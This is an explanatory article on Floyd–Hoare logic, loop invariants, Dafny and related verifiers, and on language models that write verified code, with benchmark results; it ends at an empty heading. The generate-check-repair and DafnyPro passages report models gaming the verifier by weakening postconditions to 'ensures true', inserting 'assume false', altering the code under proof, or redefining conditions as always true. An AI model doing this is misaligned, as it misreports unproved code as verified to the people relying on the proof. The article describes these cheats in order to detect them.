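# Floyd–Hoare logic and its revival in verified code generation with language models

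## Hoare triples and the rules for proving programs

Floyd–Hoare logic, or Hoare logic, is a method for proving that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. Robert Floyd set out the method for flowcharts in 1967, and Tony Hoare recast it in 1969 as a handful of rules for program text. The user attaches assertions, which are logical statements about the values of the variables, to points in the program, then proves that each assertion holds whenever the program reaches that point. For decades few programmers did this, because people had to write the assertions and proofs themselves. Language models now write many of them, and tools such as Dafny and Why3 check the result.

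The usual alternative to proving a program correct is to run it on examples. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) describes a programmer who tries particular cases, fixes what goes wrong, and after a fair variety of successes believes that the program will always work. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1969) shows how few of the possible cases such testing can cover, using the example of a circuit in Dijkstra's university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, testing them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will compute only a tiny fraction of those products in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so all of them have to be right. Dijkstra concluded that tests can reveal bugs but never rule them out, and that certainty requires examining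 the structure of the mechanism. A proof does this with variables in place of particular numbers, so one argument about x and y covers every pair.

Alan Turing had proposed a way to organise such an argument twenty years earlier, in a talk at the conference that inaugurated the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. The Turing Archive's *AMT/B/8* entry dates the talk to 24 June 1949. The programmer would write down definite assertions about the states the machine can reach, and a checker would verify them one by one, in any order. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces Turing's analogy with long addition. The carries make a long sum hard to check at one sitting, but writing down the total of each column splits the work into small independent checks.

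### Assertions on a flowchart

Floyd made this a general method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* and credited the underlying ideas to the computer scientists Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. A flowchart consists of commands joined by arrows that show how control can pass from one command to the next. Floyd's method attaches an assertion to each arrow, which should hold whenever control passes along it. Each command has a verification condition, a purely logical formula that contains no program code. If the formula is true and the assertion on the entry arrow holds when control enters the command, then the assertion on any arrow along which control leaves also holds.

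For a command that tests a condition b, with assertion P on the way in, Q₁ on the "yes" arrow and Q₀ on the "no" arrow, the verification condition is

P ∧ b ⇒ Q₁ and P ∧ ¬b ⇒ Q₀

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". Floyd's opening example adds up the numbers a₁ to aₙ in a variable S, with a counter i. On the arrow that leads into the loop's test stands the assertion that i is at most n + 1 and that S equals a₁ + … + aᵢ₋₁. The test asks whether i > n. On the "yes" arrow i must therefore be exactly n + 1, so S is the sum of all n numbers, which is the result the programmer wanted. Checking that step takes school arithmetic and no thought about how the program got there.

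If the assertion on the starting arrow is true, the first command's verification condition guarantees that the assertion on the next arrow is true when control reaches it. The same reasoning applies to each later command, so by induction on the number of commands executed, every assertion is true each time control reaches it, however many times a loop runs. Floyd already noticed that a machine could fill in most of the assertions, given those at the entrances and one in each innermost loop.

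Apt and Olderog (2019) point out in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* that recursive procedures and variable declarations do not fit readily into flowcharts. Hoare applied Floyd's treatment to program text instead of flowcharts, so that the proof of a program could follow the way its statements nest.

### The triple and the four rules of 1969

Hoare's unit of reasoning is what programmers now call a Hoare triple:

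{P} S {Q}

The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P holds before the program S runs, and S finishes, then Q holds afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. For example, the triple {x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 3} is true, where := assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left. Hoare wrote P{Q}R, with the braces around the program, Q. Later writers moved the braces to the assertions, which lets them insert further assertions anywhere in a program.

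**Assignment.** The rule is

{P[x := e]} x := e {P}

where P[x := e] is the assertion P with the expression e in place of every x. In words: whatever is to be true of x after the assignment must already be true of e before it. The rule works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. To have x ≤ 5 after x := x + 1, replace x by x + 1 in the goal:

{x + 1 ≤ 5} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 5}

So x must be at most 4 beforehand. The Software Foundations chapter *Hoare Logic, Part I* notes that the rule looks backward to almost everyone at first, and includes an exercise to refute a tempting forward rule, {true} x := e {x = e}. The assignment x := x + 1 refutes it, since the postcondition would then be x = x + 1. The forward rule fails here because x in e is the old value, while x in the postcondition is the new one. Floyd's forward version avoids this by asserting that some old value x₀ exists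 for which P held and from which e yields the current x. This is correct, but it adds a "there exists" at each assignment, whereas Hoare's version only requires replacing text.

The **rule of consequence** lets us weaken the postcondition of a proved triple or strengthen its precondition. Given {P} S {Q}, we can conclude {P} S {R} if Q ⇒ R, and {O} S {Q} if O ⇒ P. For example, the assignment rule gives {1 = 1} x := 1 {x = 1}. Since true ⇒ 1 = 1, we can conclude {true} x := 1 {x = 1}, which places no condition on the starting state.

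By the **composition rule**, {P} S₁; S₂ {Q} follows from {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}. If S₁ establishes the condition R that S₂ needs, running them in sequence leads from the precondition P to the postcondition Q.

**Iteration.** From {P ∧ B} S {P}, infer

{P} while B do S {P ∧ ¬B}

If one pass through the loop body S preserves P whenever the loop condition B is true at the start, then any number of passes, including none, preserves P. When the loop stops, B is false. Such an assertion P is called a loop invariant. It holds when the loop starts and after every pass, though it may fail temporarily during a pass.

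These rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects. The rule for "if" statements was added slightly later. To prove {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q}, one proves a triple for each branch, {P ∧ B} S₁ {Q} and {P ∧ ¬B} S₂ {Q}.

### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example program uses repeated subtraction to divide x by y, leaving the quotient in q and the remainder in r. All variables are nonnegative integers.

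```
r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

The triple to prove has the precondition "true" and the postcondition r < y ∧ x = r + y·q. The equation x = r + y·q is also the loop invariant. With x = 17 and y = 5, the variables take the following values.

| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

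After the third pass the test 5 ≤ 2 fails and the loop stops, with quotient 3 and remainder 2. The sum in the last column is 17 before and after every pass. Halfway through the first pass, r is already 12 but q is still 0, so the sum is 12 until increasing q brings it back to 17.

The proof covers every case, not just the one tested in the table. It begins with the two assignments before the loop, which must establish x = r + y·q. Working backwards, we replace q with 0 to get x = r + y·0, then r with x to get x = x + y·0. This equation is true for all x and y, so by the rule of consequence the precondition "true" is enough.

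Next comes the body of the loop, which has to end with x = r + y·q. Replacing q by 1 + q gives x = r + y·(1 + q), and replacing r by r − y gives

x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q)

The right-hand side expands to (r − y) + y + y·q, which simplifies to r + y·q, so the invariant before the pass implies the condition that the body needs. The simplification depends on the loop's test, because among nonnegative integers, subtracting y and adding it back restores r only if y ≤ r. The iteration rule lets the prover assume y ≤ r at the start of a pass.

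Since each pass preserves the invariant, the iteration rule gives x = r + y·q and ¬(y ≤ r) when the loop ends, and the second condition means r < y. The composition rule then joins the opening assignments to the loop, which completes the proof. Hoare's formal version takes twelve lines: four uses of the assignment rule, three of composition, two of consequence, one of iteration, and two facts of arithmetic. He called such proofs "excessively tedious" and expected general shortcuts to make them less so.

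Computers can represent only finitely many integers, so Hoare chose nine axioms, such as x + y = y + x, that hold both for the infinite set of nonnegative integers and for finite machine integers. They hold under each of three treatments of overflow: the program halts, the result stays at the largest representable number, or the count wraps round to zero. The division proof uses only these axioms, so it holds on machines that handle overflow in any of these ways.

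### Partial and total correctness

Now set y = 0 and keep x = 17. The test 0 ≤ r succeeds, r := r − 0 leaves r at 17, q grows by one, and the test succeeds again, for ever. The postcondition would require r < 0, which is impossible for a nonnegative integer. The triple is true all the same, and the proof has no gap in it. A triple concerns only runs that finish, and with y = 0 there are none. The iteration rule even yields

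{true} while true do skip {false}

where skip is a command that does nothing. The invariant is simply "true", and on leaving the loop one may conclude that its condition, "true", is false. No state satisfies that postcondition, and the program never arrives in one.

A triple read this way expresses partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the program finishes. Total correctness also requires the program to finish from every starting state that satisfies the precondition. Hoare acknowledged that the 1969 rules gave no basis for proving termination. A run can also fail to complete because it exceeds a particular machine's limits on number range, storage or time. Hoare thought it probably better to prove the conditional claim and rely on the machine to give a warning when it hits such a limit. He made an exception for infinite loops, since a proof that a program avoids them is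 worth having.

Floyd had already given a way to prove that a program stops. Alongside its assertion, each arrow of the flowchart has an expression whose values come from a well-ordered set, such as the nonnegative integers, in which no sequence can decrease forever. If every command lowers the value, the program must stop, because an endless run would lower it forever. Like the proof of the assertions, this proof covers the whole program by checking one command at a time.

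Floyd's paper also ends with a flowchart for division, and its precondition includes Y > 0. The decreasing quantity is a pair of numbers, X − Q and a small integer that marks the position in the flowchart. Pairs are compared in dictionary order, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. The position number falls from one command to the next. It rises from 2 to 4 on the return to the top of the loop, but Q has grown by one by then, so X − Q has dropped and the pair is smaller. X − Q cannot fall below zero because X = R + Q·Y and Y is at least 1.

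For program text Apt and Olderog give a simpler version, which adds two obligations to the iteration rule. The prover names an integer expression t, shows that the invariant implies t ≥ 0, and shows that each pass makes t smaller. For the division program t is just r. In the run above it goes 17, 12, 7, 2. With y = 0 it would stay at 17, and the proof would fail at that point, as it should. The repair is to demand y > 0 in the precondition and carry it along in the invariant:

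r ≥ 0 ∧ y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q

Turing had asked for such a quantity in 1949. His routine computed the factorial of n with two nested loops, counted by r and s, and he proposed 2^80·(n − r) + 2^40·(r − s) + k, where k marks the position in the routine. In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre proves the same routine with Why3 and treats each loop separately, so n − r is enough for the outer one. Floyd thought that most correct programs could be proved to terminate, but not all. His example of an exception is a mechanical search for proofs, which cannot be made to stop in every case without a fundamental loss of power.

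A triple can also be true because its precondition is impossible. With nonnegative variables,

{y < 0} S {q = 1000}

is true of the division program and of every other program, since no run starts in a state where y < 0. Software Foundations proves this as a general theorem: if no state satisfies the precondition, the triple holds for any command and any postcondition. Requiring termination does not help, because total correctness is also a claim about runs that start in a state satisfying the precondition. A contradiction as bare as y < 0 is easy to spot. In a precondition of twenty clauses, two of which happen to exclude each other, it is much less so, and every proof that rests on them will go through.

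Hoare's specification for division has the precondition "true" and a postcondition that mentions only the variables' final values. The program x := 0; y := 1; r := 0; q := 0 therefore satisfies it without dividing the original x by the original y, since 0 < 1 and 0 = 0 + 1·0. To rule out such programs, we can give the starting values names that no program can alter. The precondition becomes x = m ∧ y = n, and the postcondition becomes r < n ∧ m = r + n·q. Hoare's program also meets this stricter specification because it never assigns to x or y.

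### Where the 1969 rules stop

The rules are sound for the small language they cover. Any triple derived from them is true in the sense of partial correctness, provided that the implications used in the rule of consequence are true. The converse, completeness, needs a qualification because no proof system captures all the truths of arithmetic, so no set of rules that relies on arithmetic can prove every true triple. Apt and Olderog describe how the logician Stephen Cook addressed this. He assumed that the prover may consult an oracle for true assertions and that the assertion language can describe the states a program can reach. Under these assumptions, every true triple about a program with while loops has a proof. The main difficulty in showing this is finding the loop invariants.

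Real programs use many features that the four rules do not cover. Hoare listed arrays, records, files, subroutines, recursion and parallel execution among the omissions, and saw no great difficulty in any of them so long as the programming language stayed simple. This was optimistic for parallel execution. The composition rule works only if what is true at the end of S₁ is still true when S₂ begins, and a second process that writes to the same variables in between can make it false. Later researchers devised rules for parallel and distributed programs, which Apt and Olderog cover in a long chapter of their history.

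Hoare expected jumps and pointers to cause difficulty. A jump can leave a piece of code from the middle, but a triple has only one postcondition, at the end, so it cannot record what holds when the jump occurs. Floyd's flowcharts can record this on the arrow that represents the jump. Pointers can make the assignment rule fail. If p and q are two names for the same memory cell, storing 5 through p also changes what a program reads through q, but an assertion about q contains no p to replace, so the rule's substitution misses the change. The lecture slides *Hoare Logic* name separation logic as the later development of the rules for reasoning about pointers. Its assertions can state that two parts of memory do not overlap.

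## Loop invariants, verification conditions and the tools that check them

The only idea in Hoare's twelve-line proof of the division program is the invariant x = r + y·q. The rest is substitution and school algebra, which a machine can do. Floyd had already proposed that the programmer supply only the assertions at the entrances and in the innermost loops, leaving the rest to a machine. His method calculates the remaining assertions forwards, from the assertion before a command to the strongest assertion that must hold after it. Dafny and many similar tools calculate backwards instead, using rules that Dijkstra published in 1975.

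### Working backwards from the postcondition

Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) defined the weakest precondition wp(S, Q), which is true in exactly those starting states from which the program S is certain to finish with Q true. It is the "weakest" because every other precondition that guarantees the same outcome implies it. The precondition of a Hoare triple need only be sufficient, whereas Dijkstra's is also necessary and guarantees termination. Proving S totally correct for a precondition P and postcondition Q therefore means proving one implication, P ⇒ wp(S, Q).

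For programs without loops, three rules are enough to compute it:

wp(x := e, Q) = Q[x := e]

wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q))

wp(if B then S₁ else S₂, Q) = (B ⇒ wp(S₁, Q)) ∧ (¬B ⇒ wp(S₂, Q))

The assignment rule is Hoare's substitution. The sequence rule starts at the last statement and passes each result to the statement before it, so nobody has to devise the intermediate assertion R that Hoare's composition rule needs. The conditional rule requires each branch to reach Q from the states that enter it. Dijkstra stated it for a construct with any number of branches, each with its own test, and also required at least one test to be true, which is always the case with "if" and "else".

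Consider a program that sets m to the larger of x and y:

if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y

The program "if x ≥ y then m := x else m := y" has the postcondition (m = x ∨ m = y) ∧ m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y, where ∨ means "or". Replacing m by x gives (x = x ∨ x = y) ∧ x ≥ x ∧ x ≥ y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. Replacing m by y similarly gives y ≥ x. The conditional rule combines them into (x ≥ y ⇒ x ≥ y) ∧ (¬(x ≥ y) ⇒ y ≥ x), which is true for all numbers, so the program is correct from every starting state. Dijkstra used the same calculation to derive the program. The assignment m := x establishes the postcondition exactly when x ≥ y, so that condition becomes the test in front of it.

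Loops do not yield to this treatment. Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition of a loop through a series of conditions H₀, H₁, H₂ and so on, where Hₖ guarantees that the loop finishes within k passes with Q true. For the division loop, with nonnegative variables and the postcondition r < y ∧ x = r + y·q, the series begins

H₀: r < y ∧ x = r + y·q

H₁: r < 2·y ∧ x = r + y·q

H₂: r < 3·y ∧ x = r + y·q

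The loop's weakest precondition is that some Hₖ holds. A person can see that some multiple of y exceeds r exactly when y is not zero, so the whole series simplifies to y > 0 ∧ x = r + y·q. Substitution alone never produces this result, because it generates one formula after another without end. Dijkstra concluded that writing a conditional had become fairly routine, while a loop still required the "invention" of an invariant and of a decreasing quantity. Purdue University's lecture slides *Loop Invariants and Introduction to Dafny* (2025) likewise call loops the one major exception to an otherwise mechanical procedure.

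Verification tools therefore ask the programmer for the invariant I. For a loop "while B do S" with postcondition Q, they check three conditions:

- **Entry:** I holds when the loop starts.
- **Preservation:** I ∧ B ⇒ wp(S, I), so each pass that starts with I true ends with I true.
- **Exit:** I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q.

Termination adds a fourth check, on the decreasing quantity. Frade and Pinto (2008), in *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs*, derive such a checker from Hoare's rules in stages. Hoare's rules let the prover apply the rule of consequence anywhere, so Frade and Pinto first remove that choice. They then have the programmer write an assertion between every two commands. Finally, they compute those assertions backwards, so the programmer only has to supply roughly what Floyd had asked for.

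### Division in Dafny

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny the division program looks like this, where `nat` is the type of nonnegative integers:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures r < y && x == r + y * q
{
  r := x;
  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
    decreases r
  {
    r := r - y;
    q := 1 + q;
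  }
}
```

The `requires` clause is the precondition, and the `ensures` clause is the postcondition. The programmer supplies the loop invariant and, after `decreases`, a quantity used to prove that the loop terminates. A Dafny method cannot assign to its inputs, so it cannot satisfy the postcondition by overwriting x and y. For the same reason, y > 0 stays true throughout the loop, and the invariant need not include it.

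Apart from trivial checks, the program gives rise to these conditions:

| Check | Formula |
|---|---|
| Entry | x = x + y·0 |
| Preservation | x = r + y·q ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) |
| Exit | x = r + y·q ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) ⇒ r < y ∧ x = r + y·q |
| Remainder stays nonnegative | y ≤ r ⇒ r − y ≥ 0 |
| Termination | y > 0 ∧ y ≤ r ⇒ r − y < r |

Deleting the line `requires y > 0` leaves the first four formulas true, since they do not mention y > 0. The last becomes y ≤ r ⇒ r − y < r, which is false when y = 0 and r = 17, so Dafny rejects the program with an error about the `decreases` clause. Restoring the precondition fixes the error, and Dafny then requires a proof at every call to `Divide` that the divisor is positive.

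A programmer can also turn off the termination check by writing `decreases *` on both the loop and the method. The division program then passes without requiring y > 0, as it did under Hoare's 1969 rules. The Dafny documentation suggests this for programs meant to run forever and for loops whose termination nobody can prove. Its example loop halves n if n is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if n is odd, until n reaches 1. The loop terminates for every starting number only if the Collatz conjecture is true.

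An invariant can be true and still be useless. Suppose the programmer writes `invariant r <= x` in place of the equation. The remainder starts at x and only shrinks, so entry and preservation both hold. The exit condition becomes

r ≤ x ∧ ¬(y ≤ r) ⇒ r < y ∧ x = r + y·q

and this is false for x = 17, y = 5, r = 2 and q = 100. No run of the program ends with q = 100, but nothing in the invariant excludes it. After a loop Dafny can use only the invariant and the failure of the loop's test, so it reports that the postcondition may not hold, although the program is correct.

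A loop invariant can be too weak or too strong. Dafny's introductory guide shows both mistakes on a loop that counts i from 0 up to n. The invariant 0 ≤ i is too weak to prove that i equals n at the end, because it allows i to exceed n. The invariant 0 ≤ i < n is too strong. The loop doesn't preserve it, because the last iteration raises i to n. With 0 ≤ i ≤ n, the proof succeeds.

Dafny handles method calls in a similar way, using only the called method's specification, not its body. The guide's example is a method `Abs` that returns the absolute value of a number but whose postcondition is only that the result is at least 0. After `v := Abs(3)`, Dafny cannot prove that v is 3, because a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy that postcondition. Ignoring method bodies makes checking faster, since Dafny can verify each method separately, but a weak postcondition can block proofs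 elsewhere in the program.

### From the program to the solver

*ATLAS* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dafny verifies a program. Dafny translates the program and its annotations into Boogie, a simpler intermediate language made for verification. Boogie computes the weakest precondition and passes the formula P ⇒ wp(S, Q) to Z3, an SMT solver, which can automatically decide many logical formulas about numbers, arrays and other data. Z3 looks for values that would make the formula false. If it proves there are none, the program is verified.

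Z3 may also fail to reach an answer, since no solver can decide every formula that multiplies variables. The programmer then adds hints, such as an intermediate assertion or a lemma (a separately proved fact that other proofs can use). In Dafny, such hints are ghost code, which the compiler leaves out of the compiled program.

Why3, which Filliâtre used to prove Turing's factorial routine correct, divides this work among more provers. The programmer writes code and specifications in Why3's own language, WhyML. Why3 generates the verification conditions and can send each one to several SMT solvers, including Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3, since one may prove a condition that another cannot. If none of them succeeds, the condition can go to a proof assistant such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, where a person completes the proof. Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, also uses Why3. The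 C programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants in special comments, Frama-C's WP component turns them into verification conditions, and Why3 passes these to the solvers.

Lean is a proof assistant, in which a person or program constructs the proof as an object. Z3 simply accepts the entry condition x = x + y·0, while a Lean proof cites the theorem that y·0 = 0 and then the theorem that x + 0 = x. Lean's kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks each step. Users rarely write every step by hand, because Lean has commands called tactics that search for proofs. The kernel must still check whatever a tactic finds, so an error in the search cannot by itself make Lean accept a false theorem. A Dafny user has to trust the translation into Boogie, Boogie's own calculation and all of Z3.

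Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes the choice between solvers and proof assistants as a trade between automation and expressive power. Solvers make proofs quicker to write but limit what they can express, while proof assistants allow a wider range of mathematics but need more work. Dafny is the easier tool for the division program because the whole proof is an `invariant` line and a `decreases` line.

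### Why finding invariants is hard

No machine can supply that invariant in every case. Cook (1978), in *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, derives a limit on proof systems from the triple

{true} S {false}

which is true exactly when S never halts, whatever values it starts with. Suppose a tool could always find an invariant that proves a given triple, or report correctly that there is none. Applied to triples of this form, it would settle whether any given program ever halts. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

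Cook's better-known result is the completeness theorem for Hoare's rules, which assumes an expressive enough assertion language and access to every truth of arithmetic. To prove it, Cook constructs an invariant for any loop, stating that the variables have values they can reach from a permitted start after some finite number of passes. The invariant holds on entry, after zero passes, and each further pass preserves it by leading from one reachable state to another. If the triple is true, every reachable state in which the loop stops satisfies the postcondition.

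The theorem's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. In arithmetic with both addition and multiplication, a formula can describe the reachable states of any such loop, but no set of axioms yields all the truths. In arithmetic with addition alone, a procedure can decide every statement, but Cook notes that this language cannot express all the assertions programs need. For example, it cannot state the postcondition of division, which contains the product y·q.

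Cook's invariant also helps little in practice, because it restates what the loop does without simplifying it. A useful invariant is a short formula that a solver can work with, such as x = r + y·q, and finding one takes some understanding of why the program works. Checking a proposed invariant is much easier. The checker rejects wrong guesses, so a wrong guess wastes only time, and this later made finding invariants a suitable task for language models.

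### Why few programmers used it

In his 1969 paper, Hoare predicted that proofs of nontrivial programs would not become widespread until much more powerful techniques existed, and would not be easy even then. He thought the cost of errors would eventually lead programmers to adopt proofs. Testing often took more than half the time spent on a project, and errors found after release could cost even more.

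Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that proofs would not give programmers the confidence they wanted. They observed that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for mistakes, simplify it and use the result in other work. Proofs about programs, they argued, are long and dull, so nobody would read them and an error could go unnoticed.

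De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected that program proofs are too tedious for people to read and check. A proof checker can examine every step instead, so people need to examine only the checker and the specification. The social process they described is still necessary for the specification, because no checker can establish that a formal statement matches what people wanted.

In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare observed that large programs worked better than advocates of verification had feared. He credited careful design reviews, extensive testing, and defensive code that catches errors while a program runs, along with ideas from research such as structured programming and type checking. Most projects could reach tolerable reliability this way, and proof still took a lot of work.

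The seL4 project showed how much work verification can take. Its team spent about 20 person-years proving in Isabelle that an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C meets its specification, a result published in 2009. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* reports 20 lines of specification and proof for each line of code in the first version. Tan puts the usual ratio in published projects at between 3 and 10 to 1, and notes that few people can do such work productively. Verification has therefore concentrated on kernels, compilers, cryptography and other components where a mistake can do serious damage.

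Amazon's authorization engine checks whether a customer's policies allow each request to Amazon Web Services, and it runs about a billion times per second. The original engine was written in Java, and after about a decade of use its maintainers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not alter behaviour that customers relied on. Verification tools for Java handled features such as exceptions and mutable data poorly, so Chakarov and colleagues spent four years rewriting the engine in Dafny and building a compiler to turn the result into readable Java.

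The Dafny version has 2,751 lines of implementation and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. Another 1,557 lines describe how the standard Java libraries behave, which Dafny assumes without proof. The team also had to deal with brittle proofs, where a seemingly harmless edit makes the solver fail on a condition it had previously proved.

The proof that the code met the specification did not show that the specification matched the old engine, so the team made the specification executable and compared its answers with the old engine's. They also proved 52 lemmas about it, including the documented rule that a denial in any policy overrides every permission. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine alongside the old one on live requests, starting with 0.1 percent of samples and rising to all of them. The comparison exposed rare cases that the specification had described wrongly, and the team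 went through eight versions. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ samples. Amazon put the new engine into service in early 2024, and it makes decisions three times as fast as the old one.

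## Language models that write code together with its proof

Amazon's authorization engine has about four lines of specification and proof for every line of code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes writing specifications and proofs as a barrier for ordinary developers, because invariants, assertions and `decreases` clauses require logic that most have never encountered. A language model can propose an invariant in seconds and try again if it is wrong. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) calls proof writing one of the best uses of language models for this reason. Kleppmann adds that the checker is a small program that is itself verified, a description that fits a proof assistant such as Lean better than Dafny.

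### The generate-check-repair loop

Most systems that pair a model with a verifier run the same loop. It starts from a specification. The model drafts the missing code and annotations, the verifier checks the draft, and the model receives any error messages and revises. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate Dafny's annotations with a method that adds up the numbers from 0 to n. Suppose a model's first draft of such a method looks like this:

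```
method AddUp(n: nat) returns (total: int)
  ensures 2 * total == n * (n + 1)
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 2 * total == k * (k + 1)
  {
    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The code is correct and every pass preserves the invariant, but Dafny cannot prove the postcondition. When the loop stops, Dafny can infer only that k is at least n. It cannot rule out n = 3, k = 5 and a total of 15, whereas the postcondition requires 6. The error message points to the postcondition, and for some failures Dafny can also produce a counterexample like this one. The model then adds `invariant k <= n`, so k must equal n when the loop ends, and the proof succeeds.

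A model can also remove the error without proving the original specification. It could replace the postcondition with `ensures true`, or insert `assume false`, which makes Dafny assume a contradiction and accept whatever follows. The loop therefore needs a second check that compares the draft's specification with the original and searches the draft for such shortcuts. The loop ends when a draft passes both checks or the attempts run out.

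Published success rates for this loop come from tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. In annotation, the model receives finished code with its specification and adds only what the proof needs. In vericoding, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. In the hardest version, the model also writes the specification.

### Annotating existing code

The standard test of annotation is DafnyBench, which Loughridge and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of 782 Dafny programs with the `invariant` and `assert` lines removed, and the model has to put back enough of them for Dafny to verify each program.

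| Date | System and model | Programs verified |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | DafnyBench's own loop, Claude 3 Opus | 68% |
| September 2025 | The same prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% |
| January 2026 | DafnyPro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% |
| June 2026 | AxDafny, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.7% |

*DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) scored 86 percent with a much older model than the one that had scored 89 percent a few months earlier. It improved the loop around the model in three ways. The first was to prevent the model from changing the program it was meant to verify. Earlier systems had the model reproduce the whole program with annotations added, and the model sometimes changed the code as well. In one case it replaced the starting value b := a + 1 with b := a, so any proof would have been about a different program. DafnyPro strips the annotations from each draft and rejects it unless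 the remaining code is identical to the original. DafnyBench's own checks had missed some of these edits.

DafnyPro also deletes loop invariants that block verification. Models tend to write several, and one that the loop does not preserve makes verification fail even if the others would have been enough. DafnyPro removes the invariants that Dafny cannot show to be preserved and tries again with the rest. If verification still fails, it restores them, since the model may be able to repair one that the proof needs.

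The largest gain, about 10 percentage points on DafnyBench, came from eight general hints that an expert wrote by hand. One hint concerns a method that checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array `a`. The model's invariant correctly describes the first i elements, so at the end of the loop it describes `a[..a.Length]`. The postcondition describes `a[..]`, the whole array, and Dafny does not equate the two sequences until the program contains the line `assert a[..] == a[..a.Length]`. The pruning added about 3 points. Another 3.6 points came from repairing 70 benchmark programs that did not compile, so the 86 percent is not strictly comparable with other scores.

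Banerjee and colleagues then used DafnyPro's successes and failures to train smaller models. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 68 percent on 197 programs excluded from its training, about the same as Claude 3 Opus scored on the full set in 2024.

AxDafny doesn't use the hand-written hints but allows more attempts, up to 20 per program. After each attempt, the model receives its previous draft and the verifier's messages, and a separate model call summarizes the lessons of all earlier attempts in running notes. A second model checks each draft for cheating that a fixed rule would miss, such as redefining a condition to be always true. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5 percent of the programs with a single attempt, and the loop added 24 points, most of them in the first five rounds. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 54.6 to 88.9 percent.

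Breen and colleagues report a 6.5-point lead over the best earlier result. Their comparison leaves out the 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, and including it would reduce the lead to less than 4 points.

### Writing the code as well

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), the source of that figure for Claude Opus 4.1, mainly studies the harder task of writing both code and proof from a specification. It collects 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust). One task asks for a function that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. Its postcondition requires the result to be a list of zeros and ones whose value is the sum of the inputs' values. Between attempts, the model may change its code to make the proof easier.

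Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on the specifications that passed their quality checks. They gave each model five attempts per task, or ten on a set of problems about very large numbers. They counted 4,006 of the Lean tasks separately because those tasks had weak specifications that allowed trivial solutions.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% |
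| Verus | 44% | GPT-5, 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | GPT-5, 17.9% |

The first column is the one that people usually quote, but no single model achieved those rates.

Part of the gap between Dafny and Verus comes from how they treat numbers. Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so the midpoint of two positions in an array is (lo + hi) / 2. Executable Rust code uses machine integers, so Verus also requires a proof that lo + hi does not overflow. Verus is also newer, so models have had fewer examples of it to train on. For Lean, Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had trained mostly on mathematical proofs and little on proofs about programs. A person using Lean sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models in this test got such feedback only five times per task.

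The models' success rate in Lean was lowest on 603 tasks that state their specifications as Hoare triples. Bursuc and colleagues wrote these tasks from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and 7.6 percent of them were solved by at least one model. The researchers attributed the low rate to how new the Lean feature that turns a triple into verification conditions was, and expected the rate to rise as later models trained on examples of it.

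In all three languages, the models wrote programs easily but had trouble proving them correct. Success fell as solutions grew longer, while the length of the specification made less difference. Adding an English description did not help significantly.

Breen and colleagues built a harder vericoding benchmark by translating 250 programming competition problems into Dafny specifications. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6 percent in a single attempt, and AxDafny solved 56.4 percent with up to 20 attempts. AxDafny solved 75 percent of the easy problems, 52 percent of the medium ones and 28 percent of the hard ones.

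They also compiled the verified solutions to Python and ran them on the competitions' own tests. Of the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. None of the others gave a wrong answer, but they ran out of time or memory, partly because the Python code Dafny generates is slow and partly because the specifications don't limit running time. Hoare's division program is also correct but slow. It needs a billion passes to divide a billion by 1, and Dafny still accepts it. A model that looks for the program with the easiest proof will often find a slow one.

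### Writing the specification too

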